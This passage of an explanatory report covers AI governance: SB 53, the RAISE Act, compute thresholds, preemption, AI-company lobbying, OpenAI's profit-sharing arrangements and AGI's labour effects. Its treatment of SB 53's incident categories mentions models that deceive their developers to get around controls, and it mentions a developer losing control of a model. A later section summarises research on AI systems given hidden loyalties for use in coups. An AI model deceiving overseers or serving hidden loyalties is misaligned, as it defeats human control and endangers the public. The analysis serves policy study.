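The law lets each company decide what its framework says, but the attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its published framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and no public enforcement action seems to have followed. As under consumer law, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, though it must publish and explain any major change to its framework.

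A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. Late amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. They also exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

The narrower definition could matter a great deal for accidents during research. A developer that loses control of a model has to report this as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. No one is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have qualified. Another category of incident requires no injury but covers only models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The cover of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites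 the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

SB 53's whistleblower rules also mainly protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October might therefore have had little protection for what they told METR, even if they had been reporting a catastrophic danger.

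*What is California's AI safety law*, from the think tank Brookings, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation through "structured transparency". So far the public has seen only part of that evidence, because companies publish their frameworks and model reports but send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state's emergency services office. The office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of the incidents in 2027.

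New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The changes she negotiated made it resemble SB 53, with the same $500 million threshold. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has enacted the third state law on frontier developers.

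### How the compute test works

The European and Californian laws both use training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for danger. Developers can estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only those.

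Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. This is six times the European threshold but 60% of the Californian one. European law would require the model's developer to assess systemic risks, while SB 53 would not apply unless the developer had trained another model above the Californian threshold.

The result can depend on what counts as training. Suppose the developer had another model of the same size generate 50 trillion tokens of text, then kept the best tenth for training. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would add 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 5 × 10^25 operations. Counting them would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. The European rules count the computing used to generate training text. SB 53 counts the original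 training run and later changes to the model, but doesn't mention generated text.

The test can also miss very capable models. DeepSeek built R1, which competed with OpenAI's best models in early 2025, from a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek then turned the model into R1 through reinforcement learning, in which it practised on problems and learned from its successes, but this added comparatively few operations.

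Besides R1, Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that was probably below the usual thresholds but matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Models like these do better when they have longer to reason about a question. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10^15 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 10^18 to write a million. The longer reasoning may make the system much more capable, but it doesn't add to the training compute, and neither does running hundreds of copies together. Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on compute assume that progress comes mainly from ever-larger pretraining runs, and cited growing evidence that the period of such progress was ending.

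Compute still has advantages as a trigger. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that compute is fairly easy to measure, closely tracks capability among models of the same type and spares developers who can't afford huge training runs. A company also knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, when no one can yet test what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law triggered by dangerous abilities might even discourage a company from looking for them.

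The EU has more ways than California to correct the test's mistakes. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, based on its abilities or how many people use it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. The center wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on what models can do. That would fit the danger better, but developers could find it harder to know in advance whether the rules apply to them.

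### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers are using the wrong trigger for regulation. They would instead regulate any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and a legislator can understand a budget more easily than a new training method.

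Rules that apply to each model separately could also miss dangers that don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop risky projects. Two models that seem safe on their own might be dangerous together if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon.

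Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its failure can make a safe account risky overnight. They can approve a drug as a product, since it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI models seem closer to bank accounts than to drugs, because developers keep changing them and have to protect them from new attacks.

The difference is easiest to see when a model changes gradually. If the developer of the hospital model gives it a little extra training every week, a law about new models has to define when it becomes a new one. Under a company rule, the developer could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and report major decisions as they arose. The rule could require only disclosure, or also a chief risk officer, outside auditors or even constant supervision of the kind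 nuclear plants have. The two authors do not say which they would choose.

They also object to relying on rules for how AI is used. A Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about employment, banking and other services. It defined decisions so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a law would burden thousands of ordinary businesses, yet a business that uses a chatbot can't tell whether its developer has trained it to deceive people.

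A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is convincing for a company such as OpenAI, whose spending is far above $1 billion, but less so for a large conglomerate whose chips and engineers serve several businesses, since it could argue for years about which costs count. The definition also depends on whether research aims at abilities comparable to human thinking, which could bring back some of the arguments about what AGI is.

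More seriously, a spending threshold could miss a small company with a dangerous model, since R1 came close to the frontier without an enormous training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread. They think society would then need to make hospitals, power grids and other essential systems harder to attack, while still supervising the biggest developers.

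SB 53 already goes part of the way toward regulating developers rather than models. Whether it applies depends on a model's training compute, but its duties also cover the developer's security, internal decision-making and treatment of employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this sort of combination as a possible "intermediate step" in a paper published less than three months before SB 53 became law.

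An industry body with legal powers could also supervise companies. Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration in the Trump administration, for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, whereas developers could opt out of the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A government agency would supervise the organisation, and developers could appeal to that agency and then to the courts. The industry might still capture the organisation by filling it with friendly staff, so its governing rules would be very important.

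### What each approach catches in unreleased research

The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, developers of systemic-risk models must manage risks from the start of a large pretraining run. The two positions are compatible if the developer plans to sell the model. The law is less clear if the developer never sells it, because the Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal work that isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only to write research code. The AI Office could reply that the code goes into the company's next product, or that an escaped agent would affect many people's rights.

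California's law is clearer on this point. SB 53 covers a company once it starts a sufficiently large training run, and a large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally.

| Situation | Rules for uses (EU, hiring) | Rules for models (EU, systemic risk) | SB 53 | $1 billion company rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified applicants | Covered from December 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
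| A large developer tests the hospital model before selling it | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| A large developer uses a model only for its own research | Not covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| A large developer lets someone steal a secret training method | Not covered | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| A small company cheaply trains a model that is good at hacking | Not covered | Covered if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered |

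None of the laws in the table requires a covered developer to get official approval before starting a dangerous test. The company rule would require it only if lawmakers chose the strictest version. In California, the state might learn about a risky experiment from a quarterly summary after the experiment has finished.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans then tried to add a block on state AI laws to a defence bill but had to drop it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

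The debate has since turned to which laws states should keep. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states could keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to children but should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years but leave laws on its use in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the draft, California could still regulate the hiring tool but might be unable to enforce SB 53. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could override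 all three state laws on frontier developers.

The case for dividing the work this way is reasonable. A model trained in California can harm people in every state, and developers would struggle if 50 states counted training operations differently. But if the federal law were weak, no state could make up for it. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It recommended overriding fewer state laws and giving the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

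On July 23 Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan also sponsored. It would set national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by late November technology companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a "floor". A floor would normally be a national minimum that states could exceed. SB 53 therefore remains in force for now.

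### How AGI companies lobbied

OpenAI's public position and its lobbying have not always matched. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* published documents obtained from the European Commission showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company had argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The final Act largely followed this reasoning for high-risk uses, though it added separate duties for models. The rules OpenAI resisted in Europe would have applied to products it was already selling, though its lobbying is compatible with Altman's testimony if the company wanted strict rules only for much more powerful systems.

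SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier models, divided the companies in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue for damages if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued in a letter that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

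When California tried again with SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI had. It argued that conflicting state rules would slow American companies without making AI safer, and that small developers should be exempt from duplicate rules. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is sensible, but California could not have enforced a company's voluntary agreement with the federal government or the EU, and a developer might have withdrawn from either. The final law adopted only a small part of OpenAI's proposal. It allows developers to follow federal incident-reporting rules if the state finds them strict enough.

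Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would advance before Congress agreed on one. Supporting the bill required relatively little change from Anthropic, because it already published a safety framework and reports on its models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Amendments weakened SB 53 before it passed, but the record does not show which company, if any, was responsible for each change.

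Companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. Brockman is one of the donors to Leading the Future, a political group that made Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, its main target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

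## Who receives the gains and who bears the losses

Three schemes address who should get the money if a company succeeds in building AGI: OpenAI's former cap on its investors' returns, the windfall clause that researchers at Oxford proposed, and the OpenAI Foundation's current stake in OpenAI. They matter most if AGI replaces paid work, because many people would then have little income unless they received some of the profits. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 deals with how those profits should be shared.

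### Three ways to share extreme profits

When OpenAI (2019) created its commercial arm, it capped what each investor and employee could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". That fits Microsoft's reported maximum return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times. Under this scheme, the public gets whatever remains after everyone else has reached their cap.

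The cap ended with the restructuring of October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The value of that stake now rises and falls with those of other shareholders. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it gets.

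*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The promise would apply to any company that signed it and would work like an income tax, with brackets based on the company's annual profit as a share of world output.

| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
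|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. In total it owes about $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

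### What each scheme would pay

Comparing the three schemes takes some assumptions, since one depends on annual profit and the other two on the company's total value.

- The company's value equals everything it will eventually pay its owners, in today's money and before tax.
- The caps of all investors and employees add up to $500 billion, and the company pays them first. OpenAI never published the real total.
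- The Foundation keeps exactly 26%, and its warrant is left out.
- World output is $120 trillion a year. The company earns 4% of its value each year, and a yearly windfall payment is worth 25 times its amount.

| Company's value | Public share under the cap | Public share with a 26% stake | Public share under the windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion | Nothing |
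| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion | Nothing |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $70 billion ($2.8 billion a year) |

With these assumptions, the stake pays more than the cap only if the company is worth less than about $676 billion. This threshold is the total of the caps divided by 0.74. If the caps totaled only $200 billion, the threshold would be about $270 billion, and the cap would have been better for the public even at OpenAI's value in October 2025.

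However, the caps may not have stayed fixed. Microsoft's would reportedly have risen by 20% a year from 2025. If all the caps had risen at that rate, caps of $500 billion would have grown to $3.1 trillion after ten years, and the crossover point would have been about $4.2 trillion. The public would have received nothing from a company worth $1 trillion, but $6.9 trillion from one worth $10 trillion.

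The warrant would narrow the gap in the last row but not close it. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cites a report by The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reached $5 trillion. The gap at $10 trillion is $6.9 trillion. However, issuing new shares can shrink the Foundation's 26% stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which would have reduced the stake to about 22% unless the Foundation bought some of those shares or had protection against dilution.

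The windfall clause pays little in this example because its designers had far larger profits in mind. The company would owe nothing until it was worth $3 trillion, and would give away more than 26% of its profit only if it earned about 13% of world output. However, the clause could bind every developer, and its money could go to people in any country. It was also cheap to sign early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a company with a 1% chance of such a windfall would face an expected cost of about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argued that US courts would probably allow this, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost at the time the company promised it.

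This advantage is fading. At a 20% chance, the same promise would cost about $13 billion, and shareholders would be much more likely to object. No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed the clause. Its designers accept that companies might use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and that taxes might be better overall. They chose a contract because it needs only a few companies to agree, while tax reform needs a political majority.

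### The argument over dropping the cap

Altman told employees in a letter that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not suit a world with many good AGI companies (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported his more practical reason for the change, that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do the "normal things companies would do". Investors had also made $26.6 billion of funding conditional on the change, according to Obsolete.

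Critics point out that the cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Investors had little reason to insist on removing it unless that was likely, in which case the nonprofit was giving up a fortune. Obsolete describes a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the cap, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit nearly all of it.

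Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The Midas Project said OpenAI may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history".

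Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. That is persuasive for 2019, but by 2025 the caps for new investors were much lower. Altman's point about competition does support a fixed stake, because it pays something even if OpenAI is only one of several successful companies. Taylor stressed that the Foundation now has resources before AGI arrives, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades for them. The new arrangement protects the Foundation if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but gives up most of the gains if it is extremely successful. This is an odd trade for a charity whose founders expected extreme success. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman saying in 2020 that if OpenAI captured all future value, this would be "for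 sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion, more than any other US charity's. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on the tax filing, which lists $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. The Foundation has spent little of this so far, giving away about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). US private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their assets each year, which here would be roughly $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It has promised $25 billion, at first for health and for protecting society against AI's risks.

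The OpenAI Foundation's board decides who benefits from its money, so the name "the public share" overstates the public's control over it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the charity and the company are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". When Californian health insurers gave up their nonprofit status in the 1990s, they first had to set aside their charitable assets permanently for the public. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, by contrast, is still almost entirely shares in the company it supervises, so halting a profitable model would also reduce what it can give away.

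### Why a general system is a different threat to jobs

A narrow tool takes over one task and usually leaves people others to do. When software reads chest scans, doctors still have to examine patients, discuss treatment with surgeons and decide what to do when the scan and the symptoms disagree. American hospitals were struggling to hire enough radiologists almost a decade after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Cheaper scan reading can increase demand for the rest of a radiologist's work.

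Workers displaced by a general system may not be able to move to other tasks. A radiologist who moved from reading scans to planning treatment might find that the same model had learned to plan treatment too. New occupations have absorbed displaced workers in the past, but they would help only if people could do the new work better or more cheaply than the model.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation affects wages. It divides work into tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. People can do any task, and machines can do more of them as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce. As long as machines are plentiful and some essential tasks still need people, workers are the bottleneck and earn high wages.

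Let K be the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), L the amount of labour, and Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Workers earn more than an equal amount of capital as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

In Korinek and Suh's model, labour stays scarce only if capital per worker exceeds the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks they can't. That ratio is 1 when machines can do half the tasks, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. As automation leaves workers with fewer tasks, the economy needs far more capital per worker to keep labour scarce. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation, which eventually pushes wages down, and capital accumulation, which pushes them up.

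The paper's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and machines able to do 61% of tasks. If capital stayed fixed, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. With the paper's other starting values, output would by then be about 31% higher, but wages would be about 64% lower.

In the full simulations, people also save and invest, which delays or reverses the fall in wages.

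| Scenario | How fast machines learn the tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Keep rising, as output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

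In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by about 18% a year. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can do every task people can, which is stricter than most definitions. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and wages would keep rising if there were enough of these jobs. Slowing automation would help workers too, but it would reduce output by a growing amount. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek argues that economic policy should be able to adapt quickly because the scenarios differ so much.

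The basic model simplifies by assuming that a single typical household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household still gets rich from its investments. Most real households own little capital, so the same collapse would make them poor unless someone shared the returns with them.

### The case for smaller and slower effects

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects much less change. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.66% in total over ten years. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then assumed that AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27%. Because labour is a little over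 half of their total cost, this would reduce the total by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

This calculation is useful because readers can see each assumption and dispute it. If AI affected 40% of tasks and companies automated 46% of those, the gain would be four times as large, but still only about 2.6% over a decade. Companies also need time to reorganise their work, and many jobs depend on unwritten knowledge.

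But Acemoglu took his figures from studies of earlier systems. He did not estimate what would happen if AI could do nearly all mental work, or if it discovered new technologies that changed which tasks the economy needs. His estimate is therefore a good argument against expecting a boom from tools like those of 2023, but a weaker one against Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

### What studies of jobs have found

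The clearest warning sign concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They compared employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with employment in other occupations at the same companies. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it.

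*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) reports a similar pattern in data on 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. After companies advertised for staff to introduce generative AI, they employed fewer junior people than other companies, mainly because they hired fewer.

Neither study was an experiment, and other things changed at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same company removes some of these effects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they left out technology firms. But a company cutting costs might drop junior programmers before senior ones for reasons unrelated to AI.

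Broader studies have found little effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, but two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones, and an average could hide losses among a small group of new graduates.

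The evidence from early 2026 is similar. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, though young people seemed to be finding jobs in exposed occupations less often. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

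Productivity gains are easier to find in particular jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Such results can go out of date quickly, as they have in programming. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up with later tools, developers from the first trial appeared to be about 18% faster with AI. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out the possibility that AI made no difference, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it.

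These studies measure what employers did with the models of 2022 to early 2026, so they cannot show what would happen with a system that could also do the tasks displaced workers move to. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so a few years of stable wages would look much the same whether the economy was heading for AGI or for business as usual. The decline among young workers is not proof of AGI, since a narrow tool that handled junior programmers' tasks could also cause it. A better sign of AGI would be displaced workers failing to find new occupations because AI took over each one they tried.

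### If a company no longer needs its staff

Workers have power as well as wages, because employers need their cooperation. OpenAI's employees used this power in 2023 to bring Altman back. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract expire. Employees also tell regulators and journalists what managers would rather hide.

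A company whose models could do its research, security and legal work would not have to worry about a staff walkout. If its managers decided today to keep a model that is good at breaking into networks and use it secretly against competitors, they would need engineers to run the attacks and other people to keep quiet about them. With AI agents doing the work, a handful of people might be enough.

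*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to governments. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and AI systems could take over those roles. The paper warns about systems built to be loyal to one person, hidden loyalties that later versions inherit, and a small group having sole access to the best models. For example, a developer could hide a loyalty in a model it sells to an army, and the army might be unable to find it.

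The main objection is that no company will be powerful enough. If several developers have similar models, each can expose or resist the others, and customers can leave one that behaves badly. Open weights would give many more people access to capable systems. Altman made both points in his 2025 letter, which mentioned many AGI companies and a wish to "open source very capable models".

Competition has so far kept the leading US developers close together, rarely more than a few months apart. It would protect people less if AI sped up AI research so much that a short lead became a long one. Open models help only if they are nearly as good as the best private ones and people can afford the chips to run them. Competition also would not restore employees' power, since they would lose it at every company at once. AI companies' dependence on others would probably limit them for longer. They need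 chips from a few manufacturers, electricity, customers and a legal system that protects their property, and people could withhold any of these as long as people still controlled them.

None of the three sharing schemes would address this problem, because a government could receive half of a company's profits without any say in what the company's models did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

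OpenAI published its main economic ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) and called them "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the company wants a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake in the growth. OpenAI also warned that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". CFO Dive quotes its suggestion to rely more on taxing capital, through higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor". The US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on incomes and payrolls, so if wages collapsed, it would run short of money just as more people needed help.

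In June OpenAI (2026) added more conventional policies, such as training, regional centres that connect employers with colleges and unions, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

In October 2025, Anthropic published its own list of policies, grouped by how much disruption AI might cause. It suggested training grants and fewer corporate tax loopholes regardless of scale. For moderate disruption, it added help for displaced workers and taxes on computing or AI output, and for severe disruption, a national wealth fund with stakes in AI. Anthropic presented these as ideas to study and did not endorse all of them. In May 2025, Amodei had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. As one possible response, he suggested that AI companies pay the government something like 3% of the revenue from their models.

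These proposals would have to be large to make up for lost wages. A 3% levy on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $1 billion. Altman has suggested that a government fund might hold 5% of OpenAI. At the company's reported value of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), that stake would be worth about $180 for each person in the United States. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the stake would be worth about $1,500 per person, a little over a week's pay for a typical full-time worker. A fund could replace wages only if it owned a large part of the economy or AI made the economy many times bigger.

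Critics also doubt OpenAI's motives. One told Fortune (2026) that the company was "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out", though she agreed that governments were behind. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI's proposals for audits, incident reports and wider access to computing resemble parts of SB 1047, a California bill the company had opposed. A company can sensibly oppose a state bill and support a similar national policy. But all of these proposals depend on Congress, and none commits OpenAI to pay anything if Congress does nothing. OpenAI had made such a commitment through its profit cap, which it removed when the cap became expensive.

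The proposals are also mostly American. OpenAI's paper concentrates on the United States, although it accepts that the solutions "must ultimately be global". If AI replaced call centre workers in the Philippines, their government would lose the taxes they pay and could tax little of OpenAI's profit. An American wealth fund would owe the workers nothing. The windfall clause was designed to reach people like them, but no leading company is known to have signed it.
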